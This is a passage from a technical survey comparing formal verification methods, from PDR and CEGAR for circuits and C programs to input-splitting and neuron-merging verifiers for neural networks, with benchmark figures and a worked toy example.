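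The two bit-level programs differed far more, although both implement the same algorithm. ABC's PDR solved 81 more problems than nuXmv's IC3. Their input circuits differed because an external tool translated the designs into bits for ABC, while nuXmv did its own translation. Goel and Sakallah list the translation, the SAT solver, the preprocessing and the procedure for dropping literals as possible causes of the gap. On many problems, nuXmv made fewer solver calls than ABC but still took longer, which suggests that the SAT solver contributed.

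Comparisons between versions of ABC are cleaner because the rest of the program stays the same. Preprocessing raised the number of problems ABC solved by 11. In most cases where the version with preprocessing beat AVR, preprocessing alone solved the problem and PDR never ran. Adding localization abstraction and a more thorough procedure for dropping literals left ABC's total at 466.

### CEGAR and PDR on C programs

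*SMT-based Software Model Checking* (Beyer and Dangl, 2016) compared four algorithms inside CPAchecker, so all of them used the same parser, solver and encoding. Two of them, predicate abstraction and Impact, are forms of CEGAR. The others are bounded model checking and k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for k steps in a row and tries to prove it for the next. The test set had 4,779 C programs, 1,320 of them with known bugs, and the limit was 15 minutes of processor time.

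| Algorithm | Correct proofs | Bugs found | Average seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-induction | 2,116 | 366 | 79 |
| Predicate abstraction | 2,007 | 318 | 49 |
| Impact | 1,967 | 339 | 50 |
| Bounded model checking | 649 | 375 | 29 |

The two CEGAR algorithms, predicate abstraction and Impact, solved similar numbers of programs, but each solved some that the other could not. On one program, predicate abstraction needed nine refinements, while Impact timed out after 129. On another, Impact finished after seven refinements, while predicate abstraction timed out after three because it spent over 80% of its time computing abstractions. Both did better than k-induction on Linux device drivers, where much of the code is irrelevant to the property, but k-induction did much better on programs in which almost every variable mattered.

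In this test, an interval analysis ran alongside k-induction and supplied it with invariants. *Software Verification with PDR* (Beyer and Dangl, 2019) found that such invariants make a large difference on a newer set of 5,591 programs. Without them, k-induction proved 1,239 programs safe. In the next test, on the remaining 2,893 safe programs, it could prove another 1,117 with invariants from simple data-flow analyses.

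The 2019 study also added CTIGAR, a form of PDR, to CPAchecker. CTIGAR gave 1,087 correct answers, 19% of the total. Predicate abstraction had reached 49% in 2016 with the same framework, solver and time limit, but on different programs and machines. The large gap suggests that PDR was the weaker method for typical C programs, at least in this implementation.

Results from VVT, another tool that runs CTIGAR, show how much the implementation matters. VVT gave 739 correct answers, but only 352 were for programs that CPAchecker's version also solved. VVT often failed because it could not read the C code, so comparing the two tools' totals reveals little about CTIGAR itself.

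Beyer and Dangl then used PDR to support k-induction. When k-induction failed on a state, a PDR-like procedure generalised the state and looked for an invariant to exclude it. This produced proofs for 449 of the 2,893 programs, compared with 1,117 for data-flow analysis. Using both produced 1,119, only two more than data-flow analysis alone, apparently because most of these programs need only simple invariants. An analysis that tracks ranges of values could also prove 437 of the 449 programs.

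PDR did better when the invariant was less standard. Beyer and Dangl wrote seven small programs to test this. In one, x starts at 0 and repeatedly increases by 4, and the program checks that x is divisible by 4. The data-flow analyses had a template for odd and even numbers but none for multiples of 4. Using all their templates, the data-flow analyses solved four of the seven programs, while k-induction with PDR solved all seven in under five seconds each.

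Several other tools could also solve these programs. Ultimate Automizer, which combines predicate abstraction with automata, solved all seven using the SMT solver Z3. A reimplementation of its algorithm in CPAchecker also succeeded with Z3 but failed with another solver, MathSAT5, which did not produce suitable interpolants. Both CEGAR and the predicate-based versions of PDR depend on interpolants, so a difference caused by the solver can be mistaken for a difference between algorithms.

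At the International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) in 2016, ten of the 13 entrants in the overall category used some form of predicate abstraction with CEGAR, lazy abstraction or k-induction, according to Beyer and Dangl. In the 2019 competition's category for programs with difficult loops, VeriAbs gave 182 correct answers on 208 programs, followed by Ultimate Taipan with 150 and Ultimate Automizer with 144. One of VeriAbs's techniques replaces a loop with a direct calculation of the loop's result. When Beyer and Dangl ran their own methods under the same conditions, k-induction with PDR solved 114 programs, and adding data-flow analysis raised this to 126. K-induction with PDR was faster than VeriAbs on most of the programs that both could solve, in many cases by a factor of more than ten.

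## Specification-guided splitting of a network's inputs

CEGAR refines an abstraction by splitting blocks of states. A feedforward network has no states to split, but a verifier can split its region of inputs instead. In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) compute bounds on the output over a box of inputs and cut the box in half if the bounds are too loose to prove the property. They call the method analogous to CEGAR and PDR, but only in part of one sentence, and the algorithm's form comes from the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, a 1970s method for finding the smallest or largest value of a function.

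That algorithm belongs to interval analysis, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. In the 1960s, Ramon Moore showed how to find a function's range as precisely as desired by dividing the input box into a uniform grid, bounding the function on each piece and combining the results. With n inputs and N pieces per input, this takes N^n evaluations, and halving the error multiplies the work by 2^n. Skelboe's *Computation of rational interval functions* (1974) introduced a more efficient method. Madsen and Skelboe explain in *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization* that this method recomputes only the pieces that affect the ends of the final range.

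Gutowski's *Power and beauty of interval methods* describes a version that finds a minimum. This version keeps a list of boxes and an upper limit on the minimum, based on the values found so far. It discards every box whose lower bound is above this limit and cuts the others in half across their longest side. Xiang and colleagues replace the moving limit with a fixed one, the boundary of the unsafe set.

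### Interval bounds

Suppose a layer maps x to φ(Wx + θ), and each input x_j lies between l_j and u_j. The output of neuron i then lies between

- φ(θ_i + Σ_j min(w_ij l_j, w_ij u_j)) and
- φ(θ_i + Σ_j max(w_ij l_j, w_ij u_j)).

The minimum uses l_j where the weight is positive and u_j where it is negative, and the maximum does the opposite. The formulas require an activation function φ that never decreases, such as ReLU, tanh or the logistic function. The resulting intervals become the input intervals of the next layer.

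These bounds are exact for one neuron in the first layer. They become loose in later layers because the calculation treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs, which Gutowski calls the dependency problem. For the small network from earlier, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the calculation gives the output interval [−1, 2], although the true range is [0, 1].

Xiang and colleagues call the difference between the two widths the excess width. For a network with L layers, they prove that it is at most

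ξ^L · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · w,

where w is the length of the input box's longest side. The constant ξ limits how strongly an activation function can magnify a change in its input, and is 1 for ReLU. For ‖W‖, one can take the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron.

For f, these sums are 1 in the hidden layer and 2 in the output layer, so the excess is at most 2w. The excess reaches this limit on [0, 1], where f is always 1 but the output interval is [0, 2]. It is zero on [−1, 0]. The same network can therefore need small boxes in one part of its input space but not in another.

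Because the limit shrinks in proportion to w, small enough boxes let a verifier prove any property that the network satisfies with some margin. The limit gives little indication of how small the boxes must be in practice. For ten ReLU layers whose largest sums are all 3, the factor multiplying w is already 59,049.

### The algorithm and a run of f

The algorithm starts with a list that contains one box covering all permitted inputs. It then repeats these steps:

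1. Remove a box from the list and compare its output interval with the unsafe set. If they do not overlap, the box is safe and needs no further work.
2. If they overlap and the box is wider than a chosen tolerance ε, cut it in half, compute the output interval of each half and add both to the list.
3. If they overlap and the box is no wider than ε, stop and return "Uncertain".

If the list becomes empty, the algorithm returns "Safe". For f, the requirement is that the output is at most 1.6.

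| Box | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Output interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | cut |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | safe |
| [0, 1] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | cut |
| [0, 0.5] | [1, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | safe |
| [0.5, 1] | [1.5, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | safe |

Three boxes complete the proof. A stricter requirement takes more boxes, because the algorithm's upper bound on the output is 1 + w for any box of width w that lies between 0 and 1. Proving that the output is at most 1.01 takes 129 boxes, of which 128 lie between 0 and 1. The output is also never more than 1, but the algorithm cannot prove this with boxes of any width, so it returns "Uncertain". It also returns "Uncertain" when a requirement is false, so it is sound but not complete.

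### Comparison with a uniform grid

Xiang and colleagues compared the algorithm with their earlier method of dividing the input region into equal boxes, presented in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017).

One test used a network with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons. Each input ranged from −5 to 5, and a result was unsafe if both outputs were at least 1. In another test, a network predicted the position of a robot arm's end from the angles of its two joints. Its training data covered angles from 75 to 105 degrees, but the proof had to cover 60 to 120 degrees.

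| Problem | Uniform grid | Specification-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 111,556 boxes, 294.37 s | 4,095 boxes, 21.45 s |
| Robot arm | 729 boxes | 15 boxes, 0.27 s |

On the random network, the guided method used 3.7% as many boxes as the uniform grid but took 7.3% as much time, probably because the count includes only the final boxes. To end with 4,095 boxes, the method must also evaluate the 4,094 boxes it cuts, for a total of 8,189 evaluations. Evaluations averaged about 2.6 milliseconds, the same as for the uniform grid.

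Xiang and colleagues attribute the savings to the specification, but the two methods also bound each box differently. The 2017 method evaluates the network at the centre of a box, calculates how far each neuron can deviate from its value there, and applies the largest deviation in a layer to every neuron in that layer. For f on [−1, 0], it allows ReLU(x) to deviate by 0.5, although ReLU(x) is always zero there, and gives the output interval [−0.5, 1.5] instead of [0, 1]. The interval formulas never give looser bounds than this method, so they would need fewer boxes even on a uniform grid.

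The robot-arm grid may also have been finer than necessary. Xiang and colleagues first tried boxes 0.1 radians wide, which were too coarse to prove safety, although 5,000 random inputs produced no unsafe output. They then used boxes 0.04 radians wide, which gives the 27 by 27 grid, and reported no width in between. The experiments show that the new method needs much less computation than the old one, but not how much of the reduction comes from using the specification to guide the splitting.

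For f, guidance alone saves at most about half the boxes. A uniform grid with the same interval formulas needs four boxes instead of three for the bound of 1.6, and 256 instead of 129 for 1.01. The saving can be larger with two inputs if only a small part of the region produces outputs near the unsafe set.

### Why many inputs are a problem

The third experiment used a network with 400 inputs, one hidden layer of 25 neurons and an accuracy of about 97.5% on 20-by-20-pixel images of handwritten digits. Xiang and colleagues let each pixel in a 3-by-3 patch at the top left corner change by up to 0.5 in either direction. For an image of the digit 2, the algorithm proved after 512 bisections that no such change alters the label. It proved the same for all 5,000 images. Changes to a 4-by-4 patch, however, could make the network label the 2 as a 1.

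The number 512 is 2^9, the number of boxes produced by halving the range of each of nine pixels once. This suggests that the algorithm had to split all nine ranges everywhere, in which case guidance produced no fewer boxes than a uniform grid would. Halving the ranges of all 400 pixels would produce 2^400 boxes, a number with 121 digits, and one cut per pixel might not be enough.

Guidance helps more with precision than with the number of inputs. Madsen and Skelboe estimate how many evaluations are needed to calculate the range of a function with n inputs to within ε. For constants K₁ and K₂, a uniform grid takes (K₁/ε)^(n/2) evaluations, even with a more accurate way of bounding each piece. Skelboe's algorithm takes K₂ · 2^n · log₂(K₁/ε), assuming that the function has only finitely many isolated peaks and troughs. This number grows only logarithmically with 1/ε, but still exponentially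 with n.

The size of the network matters less directly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The competition's image classifiers typically have thousands of inputs. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, can split inputs on small problems, but on larger networks it splits individual ReLU neurons into their cases. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), many recent verifiers split neurons because this scales better than splitting inputs.

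### Guidance by a specification or by a counterexample

Boxes correspond to blocks of states in CEGAR, and cutting a box corresponds to refinement. Together, the output intervals of the two halves still contain every possible output for inputs in the original box, and they never extend beyond that box's output interval. The property determines which boxes the algorithm cuts, just as it helps determine where CEGAR and PDR add detail.

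The methods differ in what they do after a proof attempt fails. CEGAR obtains a specific abstract violation and replays it on the concrete system to find where it fails. One could do the same for f on [0, 1]. Its upper bound of 2 combines the value of ReLU(x + 1) at x = 1 with the value of ReLU(x) at x = 0. No single input produces both values, so this violation is spurious. A useful refinement would record that the two neurons always differ by 1 on [0, 1], which proves that the output is always 1 there.

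The 2018 algorithm does not examine these values. It checks only whether the output interval overlaps the unsafe set. If they overlap, it cuts the box in half, whatever the cause. The specification guides this splitting by identifying where the abstraction is too coarse for the proof. Counterexample-guided methods also use a particular spurious counterexample to decide what information to add.

The relation between the two neurons proves the bound of 1.01 on [0, 1] at once, while repeated halving needs 128 boxes. CEGAR had a similar problem with the counter when it separated states one by one instead of splitting them by parity, so a counterexample does not guarantee a good refinement. But it does provide information that the 2018 algorithm never collects.

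The algorithm also cannot report a violation, because it never tests a concrete input. The 2017 method evaluated the network at the centre of each box and returned "Unsafe" if the centre was a permitted input that violated the property.

The similarity to PDR is weaker. Once a box is proved safe, that result holds for the rest of the run, much like a clause in PDR. But PDR generalises from each blocked state, whereas the 2018 algorithm never extends a safe box beyond its edges. It also doesn't compute an inductive invariant, since each input passes through the layers only once.

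### ReluVal

Wang, Pei and colleagues introduced ReluVal, another verifier that bisects inputs, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). They describe the bisection as similar in spirit to abstraction refinement and cite *Lazy Abstraction*. If the bounds for a box are inconclusive, ReluVal first tests a concrete input, by default the midpoint, and reports a violation if it finds one. Otherwise it bisects the box.

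ReluVal splits the range of the input that it estimates can change the output most. For each input, it multiplies an upper bound on how steeply the output can change by the width of that input's range, then chooses the input with the largest product. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range and does not need to split it.

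ReluVal also gets tighter bounds from symbolic intervals, which keep each neuron's bounds as linear formulas in the inputs for as long as possible so that related terms can cancel. On the full range of f, ReLU(x) is unstable, so ReluVal replaces it with the plain interval [0, 1] and still obtains [−1, 2]. After a cut at 0, the output is x + 1 on the left and (x + 1) − x = 1 on the right, so two boxes are enough to prove that the output is at most 1, which the 2018 algorithm cannot do. The check for rising outputs makes even this cut unnecessary, because on the full range ReLU(x + 1) has slope 1 and ReLU(x) has a slope between 0 and 1, so f never falls and its maximum is f(1) = 1.

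ReluVal immediately reports a violation of the requirement that f is at most 0.9, because it tests the midpoint and finds f(0) = 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the 2018 algorithm makes at least eight cuts before it returns "Uncertain".

ReluVal chooses the next cut based on the inputs' estimated influence over the whole box. It also tests a midpoint, but this does not make it counterexample-guided in CEGAR's sense, because the midpoint does not come from the failed proof and, if it satisfies the property, does not affect the next cut.

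Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Across 15 properties, they report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, the SMT-based verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. The speedup varied widely. On one property, ReluVal took 117,243 seconds and Reluplex took 123,420, while on another ReluVal took 0.1 seconds and Reluplex took 2,556.

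ReluVal's concrete tests also found violations in all 40 cases known to have them. A leading gradient-based attack, which searches for violations but cannot prove safety, found them in 24 of the 40 cases, using 50 random starting points.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each technique helped. Symbolic intervals reduced the average number of successive cuts by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. Choosing inputs by influence reduced the number of cuts by only 11%, but the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in successive cuts can save a lot of time because each further level of cuts can double the number of boxes.

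On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when every pixel could change by at most 1, and 721 when the limit was 2. Larger changes led to more timeouts. Splitting every pixel's range just once would create 2^784 regions, far too many to check, so these proofs must depend mainly on the tighter bounds.

### Input splitting in current verifiers

Later verifiers kept ReluVal's additions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bisection loop in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. α,β-CROWN searches for a violation by gradient descent before the first split and keeps searching inside the smaller boxes.

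The simplest rule is to split the input with the widest range, but *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on neural feedback systems, points out that this ignores how the network depends on each input. α,β-CROWN can instead use the linear lower bound on the output. It multiplies the absolute value of each input's coefficient by the width of that input's range and splits the input with the largest product. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule, although it does not always improve the result.

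CORA, which came fourth in the competition, uses the specification both to decide whether to split and to narrow the region it still has to check. Kaulen and colleagues report that it narrows the region by repeatedly computing an enclosure of the unsafe inputs. It combines this with splitting both inputs and neurons.

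## Merging neurons and splitting them again

ReluVal and the 2018 algorithm split the input region and do not change the network. A verifier can also keep the region whole and replace the network with a simpler over-approximation. If it finds a violation in the simpler network, it runs the original network on the same input to check whether the violation is real. This check is harder in CEGAR for circuits, which must follow an abstract path through sets of concrete states.

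### Boxes around a curve

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella used such a loop to check a network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's end position from the angles of its six joints. The difficulty was that the hidden neurons apply the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which solvers for linear arithmetic cannot handle. The function's slope is never more than 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over an interval of length p. They therefore covered the curve with boxes p wide and p/4 high, and let a neuron in the abstraction output any value in the box that contains its input.

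After a spurious counterexample, Pulina and Tacchella's tool divides p by a fixed number and tries again with smaller boxes for every neuron. Because the tool does not use the counterexample to decide where more precision would help, they call the method counterexample-triggered, rather than counterexample-guided, abstraction refinement.

The positions in the training data lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The tool needed 8 rounds to find an input for which the network predicts a position outside that range, and 12 rounds to find one outside ±0.55. It proved that all predictions lie within ±0.575 in 11 rounds, and within ±0.6 in one. It needed the most rounds near the network's true limit, where a small error in the abstraction can change the answer. Pulina and Tacchella also found that adding the spurious counterexamples to the training data produced safer networks.

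No run in this test took more than seven seconds, but according to Elboher and colleagues, the method could handle only a few dozen neurons. The boxes simplify each neuron's function but leave the number of neurons unchanged.

### Four classes of neuron

Elboher and colleagues' method, which later papers call CEGAR-NN, reduces the number of neurons by merging them. It applies to ReLU networks with one output y and to queries about whether y can exceed a constant c. Adding a few neurons can bring many other queries into this form. To check whether y2 can be greater than y1 or greater than y3, for example, one adds ReLU(y2 − y1) and ReLU(y2 − y3) and checks whether their sum can exceed 0.

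The merged network's output must be at least as high as the original's for every input. If it never exceeds c, the original output cannot exceed c either. To guarantee this, the tool has to know how each neuron affects the output, and in a trained network a neuron usually raises some neurons in the next layer and lowers others. The tool therefore copies neurons until each copy has a clear effect:

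- A neuron is *pos* if all its outgoing weights are positive and *neg* if they are all negative.
- A neuron is *inc* if raising its value raises the network's output and *dec* if lowering its value does so.

The tool first replaces each hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones. The tool then works backwards from the output, which is inc by definition, and splits each copy again if necessary so that each resulting neuron leads only to inc neurons or only to dec neurons.

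| Class | Outgoing weights | Leads to | Incoming weights after a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| pos, inc | positive | inc neurons | maximum |
| neg, inc | negative | dec neurons | maximum |
| pos, dec | positive | dec neurons | minimum |
| neg, dec | negative | inc neurons | minimum |

One neuron can become at most four. The copies all have the same value and together have the same outgoing weights as the original neuron, so the network still computes the same function.

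### Why a merge never lowers the output

The tool may merge two neurons if they are in the same layer and the same class. For each neuron in the layer before, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights if the class is inc, and the smaller if it is dec. For each neuron in the layer after, it takes the sum of the two outgoing weights.

Suppose two neurons are pos and inc, with values v and v′ and outgoing weights a and b to the same neuron in the next layer. The merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights on each incoming edge. Its inputs are ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, so the larger weights cannot decrease the weighted sum. ReLU is non-decreasing, so the merged neuron's value t is at least as large as both v and v′. It contributes (a + b)t to the next neuron, which is at least the original av + bv′. The next neuron is inc, so the network's output cannot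 fall. The argument for the other three classes is similar, with the directions reversed where necessary.

In an example from the paper, three neurons that are pos and inc have two inputs:

- v1 = ReLU(x1 − 2x2)
- v2 = ReLU(4x1 − x2)
- v3 = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2)

Merging all three neurons gives ReLU(4x1 − x2), because 4 is the largest weight on x1 and −1 is the largest on x2. If the outgoing weights are 5, 3 and 4, the original network outputs 5·1 + 3·4 + 4·2 = 25 for the input (1, 0), while the merged network outputs 12·4 = 48.

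Repeated merging leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, however wide the layer was. But it cannot simplify the running example f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), because one hidden neuron is pos and inc and the other is neg and dec.

### The loop and the choice of a split

The merged network goes through the usual CEGAR loop. After a spurious counterexample, the tool separates a neuron from its group, recomputes the weights and repeats the query. The refined network's output always lies between the original network's and the previous abstraction's. If the verifier always reaches an answer, the loop must end, because the groups can be split only finitely many times.

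The tool uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split off. It scores each original neuron by taking the difference between its value and that of the merged neuron that represents it, for this input, and multiplying it by the largest difference between their incoming weights. The merged neuron in the example has the value 4 for the input (1, 0).

| Neuron | Value | Largest weight difference | Score | Output after splitting it off |
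|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | 3 | 3 · 3 = 9 | 33 |
| v2 | 4 | 0 | 0 · 0 = 0 | 30 |
| v3 | 2 | 2 | 2 · 2 = 4 | 40 |

The tool splits off v1, which has the highest score, and leaves v2 and v3 merged. This lowers the output from 48 to 33, but splitting off v2 would lower it to 30. Both of the merged neuron's incoming weights come from v2, so v2 does not differ from the merged neuron and scores zero. Yet v2 is why the merged neuron approximates v1 and v3 so poorly. The last column uses outgoing weights of 5, 3 and 4, but v2 would be the best choice for this input with any positive weights for v1 and v2 that add up to 8.

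If c were 32, the input (1, 0) would still be a counterexample after the tool split off v1, although splitting off v2 would have removed it. CEGAR-NN may therefore need several splits to remove one counterexample, whereas each split in CEGAR for circuits removes the spurious path that prompted it.

### Where to start

Elboher and colleagues tried two ways of building the initial abstraction. One merges everything it can. The other picks some permitted inputs beforehand, then repeatedly merges the pair of neurons whose incoming weights are most alike until one of those inputs violates the property in the merged network. In the example, it would first merge v1 and v3, whose weights differ by at most 1, and leave v2 separate, which gives an output of 30.

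In tests by Elboher and colleagues, the coarsest start was almost always faster than the careful start, even though the careful start should need fewer refinements. They suggest that queries on very small networks are so easy that extra rounds of refinement add little time. They counted only the time the verifier spent on queries, not the time for merging and splitting.

### Results on ACAS Xu

The tests used the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, which the initial copying can increase to 1,200. The verifier was Marabou, which is sound and complete. It treats a network as linear constraints plus ReLU constraints, solves the linear part by linear programming, and splits a ReLU into its two cases when necessary. Each query had a 20-hour time limit.

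One set of 90 queries checked two properties on each of the 45 networks. The properties came from a list that included advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. A second set, of 900 queries, tested whether a small change to the input could make the network give its second-ranked advice instead.

| | 90 queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
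| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time for Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the final merged network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only queries that both methods solved, and the sizes compare with 310 neurons in the original network, including inputs and outputs. On the 90 queries, merging solved more and was about 60 times faster. On the robustness queries, it cut the typical time from 15 seconds to a fraction of a second but failed on 95, compared with seven for Marabou alone. If every failed query ran to the time limit, the failures took 1,900 hours with merging and 140 hours without it. Someone who needs all 900 answers would therefore be better off using Marabou alone or running both methods at once.

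The robustness queries also suited a coarse abstraction because Elboher and colleagues chose inputs for which the network's preferred advice scored far better than the alternative. The verifier could therefore prove the property even if the merged network overestimated the output considerably.

The figure of 385 neurons is harder to explain, because the merged networks that settled the 90 queries were on average larger than the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the merged networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. Copying may also inflate the count, because copies of a neuron always have the same value and so add no new combinations of ReLU cases. However, a verifier that does not recognise them as copies may still split each one separately.

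### Freezing neurons

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduce the copying. Their tool, NARv, uses only the inc and dec classes, so a network at most doubles in size. The distinction between pos and neg is unnecessary because, if every neuron is inc or dec, all the weights from inc neurons to a given neuron have the same sign, as do those from dec neurons. Adding the outgoing weights is therefore safe.

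NARv can also simplify a network with Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. For an inc neuron, the constant is an upper bound on its value, and for a dec neuron, it is a lower bound. NARv gets these bounds from ReluVal. To refine the network, NARv uses Split to undo a merge and Recover to restore a frozen neuron. Freezing can lose less precision than merging two very different neurons. In one example, the original output is 5, merging two neurons raises it to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7. In f, NARv could freeze ReLU(x) at 0, but the remaining term ReLU(x + 1) reaches 2. The requirement that f is at most 1.6 would then fail, and NARv would have to recover the neuron.

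Liu and colleagues also found that when two adjacent layers both contain merges, the resulting abstraction depends on the order of the merges. Elboher and colleagues treat an abstraction as determined by which neurons it groups, which holds for merges within a layer. Suppose two neurons each connect to a different neuron in the next layer with weight 1 and have no other outgoing weights. If the tool merges the earlier pair first, the merged neuron has a weight of 1 to each later neuron, and merging the later pair takes the maximum of these weights, which is 1. If it merges the later pair first, each earlier neuron has a weight of 1 to the merged neuron, and merging the earlier pair adds these weights to give 2. NARv therefore records which merges depend on which and undoes them only in a permitted order.

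Liu and colleagues compared NARv with both versions of CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu, using Marabou for all three. Each row of the table covers 900 robustness problems, with a time limit of one hour per problem. The sizes are the average number of hidden neurons in the final network, taken over the problems each tool solved.

| Largest input change | NARv: solved, size | CEGAR-NN, careful start | CEGAR-NN, coarsest start |
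|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888, 271 | 892, 860 | 884, 828 |
| 0.02 | 881, 210 | 815, 882 | 731, 824 |
| 0.03 | 893, 212 | 497, 887 | 368, 784 |
| 0.04 | 886, 229 | 327, 884 | 233, 684 |

NARv's final networks had fewer hidden neurons than the original 300, whereas CEGAR-NN's had more than 600. The careful start also solved more problems than the coarsest start for every size of change, the opposite of the 2020 result. The shorter time limit may be one reason, since a coarse start leaves more refinement to do. The problems may also have been harder to prove with a coarse network.

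Liu and colleagues compared NARv with Marabou alone in a separate test, using a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 25 problems for each size of change. For changes of up to 0.02, both solved all 25 problems, but NARv took 100 seconds on average and Marabou took 60. For changes of up to 0.05, NARv solved 20 and Marabou solved seven. Merging and freezing therefore helped on the hard problems but added time on the easy ones.

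### Cutting connections in image networks

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, give merging less to work with but have a different weakness to exploit. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of the layer before it. Cutting its incoming connections can therefore make a whole cone of earlier neurons irrelevant. CNN-Abs, the tool that Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe, uses this in three steps:

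1. It chooses a convolutional or pooling layer as deep in the network as possible and calculates a range for each of its neurons.
2. It disconnects these neurons from everything before them and treats them as new inputs that can take any value in their ranges.
3. It deletes all earlier neurons that no longer affect the output.

The abstraction loses the relation between neurons. In a small example from the paper, a hidden neuron always equals the input x, so the output is always 0. After the cut, the neuron and x can vary independently between −1 and 1, and the output can reach 2.

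CNN-Abs refines by reconnecting neurons in order of importance. Ostrovsky and colleagues tested five ways of ranking them, including by a neuron's distance from the centre of the image and by its average value on test images of the same class. None of these uses the spurious counterexample, so the refinement is counterexample-triggered in Pulina and Tacchella's sense. The choice of ranking made little difference, even with a random order in the comparison.

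On 900 robustness queries for three digit classifiers, CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many as Marabou alone. On the queries both solved, its average time was 15.7% lower. The gains came from queries where the property was true. CNN-Abs proved 61 properties on which Marabou timed out, mostly with small networks and few refinements. When the property was false, CNN-Abs often had to restore the entire network and took about as long as Marabou. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective.

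### Raising the threshold

A merge can raise the output so much that even a property with a wide margin fails. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool, CEGARETTE, that compensates by changing the property together with the network. In the paper's example, an input x between 20 and 21 feeds two neurons with the values 10x and x, and the output is 3·10x + 4·x = 34x. The output lies between 680 and 714 and must be at most 800. Merging the two neurons gives 70x, which lies between 1,400 and 1,470. CEGAR-NN would find a spurious counterexample and split the only merged neuron, which would restore the original network.

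However, the merge raised the output by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686. CEGARETTE adds this amount to the threshold and checks whether the merged output is at most 1,486. The merged output meets this bound, which proves the original requirement.

CEGARETTE's published rule for raising the threshold can complete a proof only if the bound on the original network is already sufficient. CEGARETTE calculates an upper bound u on the original output and a lower bound l on the merged output separately, and raises the threshold c by l − u if this is positive. If u is above c, the new threshold, c + l − u, is below l, so every permitted input violates the merged query. The example does not show this limitation because u is 714, which is below 800 and so already proves the requirement without any merging. Comparing the two outputs for the same input would avoid the problem. In the example, their difference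 is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is never less than 720.

Across ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries and CEGAR-NN finished 1,618. CEGARETTE also usually needed fewer refinements, but on one of the digit classifiers it finished 529 queries to CEGAR-NN's 595. The ACAS Xu results suggest that most of the gain came from tighter symbolic bounds. CEGARETTE finished 851 queries with those bounds but only 397 with simple interval bounds, the same number as CEGAR-NN. The symbolic bounds could probably have proved many of the additional queries on their own.

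### Explanations that come with a proof

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses merged networks to explain why a classifier gave an image a certain label, rather than to check a single property. An explanation is a set of pixels. It is sufficient if fixing those pixels' values keeps the label the same however the other pixels vary within a given range. A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any one pixel breaks this guarantee.

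The standard method starts with all the pixels and uses a verifier to check, for each pixel in turn, whether the remaining ones would still be sufficient. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 784 queries. Bassan and colleagues run each query on a merged network first. If the verifier proves there that the pixel is unnecessary, they remove it. If not, they test the counterexample on the original network. If the label changes there too, they keep the pixel; otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and they try again with a slightly larger merged network.

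This reduced the computing time by 41%, 36% and 56% on three image datasets. It also gave better results when time ran out. After 100 seconds on digit images, explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. Part of this benefit came from changing the network's size during the search. When Bassan and colleagues fixed the size in advance, explanations had 286 pixels at the best setting they tried, which was half of the neurons.

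Refinement is more likely to help here than in an ordinary query, because there are hundreds of related questions and small networks can answer most of them. Stopping early also gives a useful result, since the current set of pixels is always sufficient, even if it is not yet minimal. Alternatives that provide no proof are less reliable. Anchors, a popular sampling method, took about half a second per digit image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient.

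### Proofs that survive a merge

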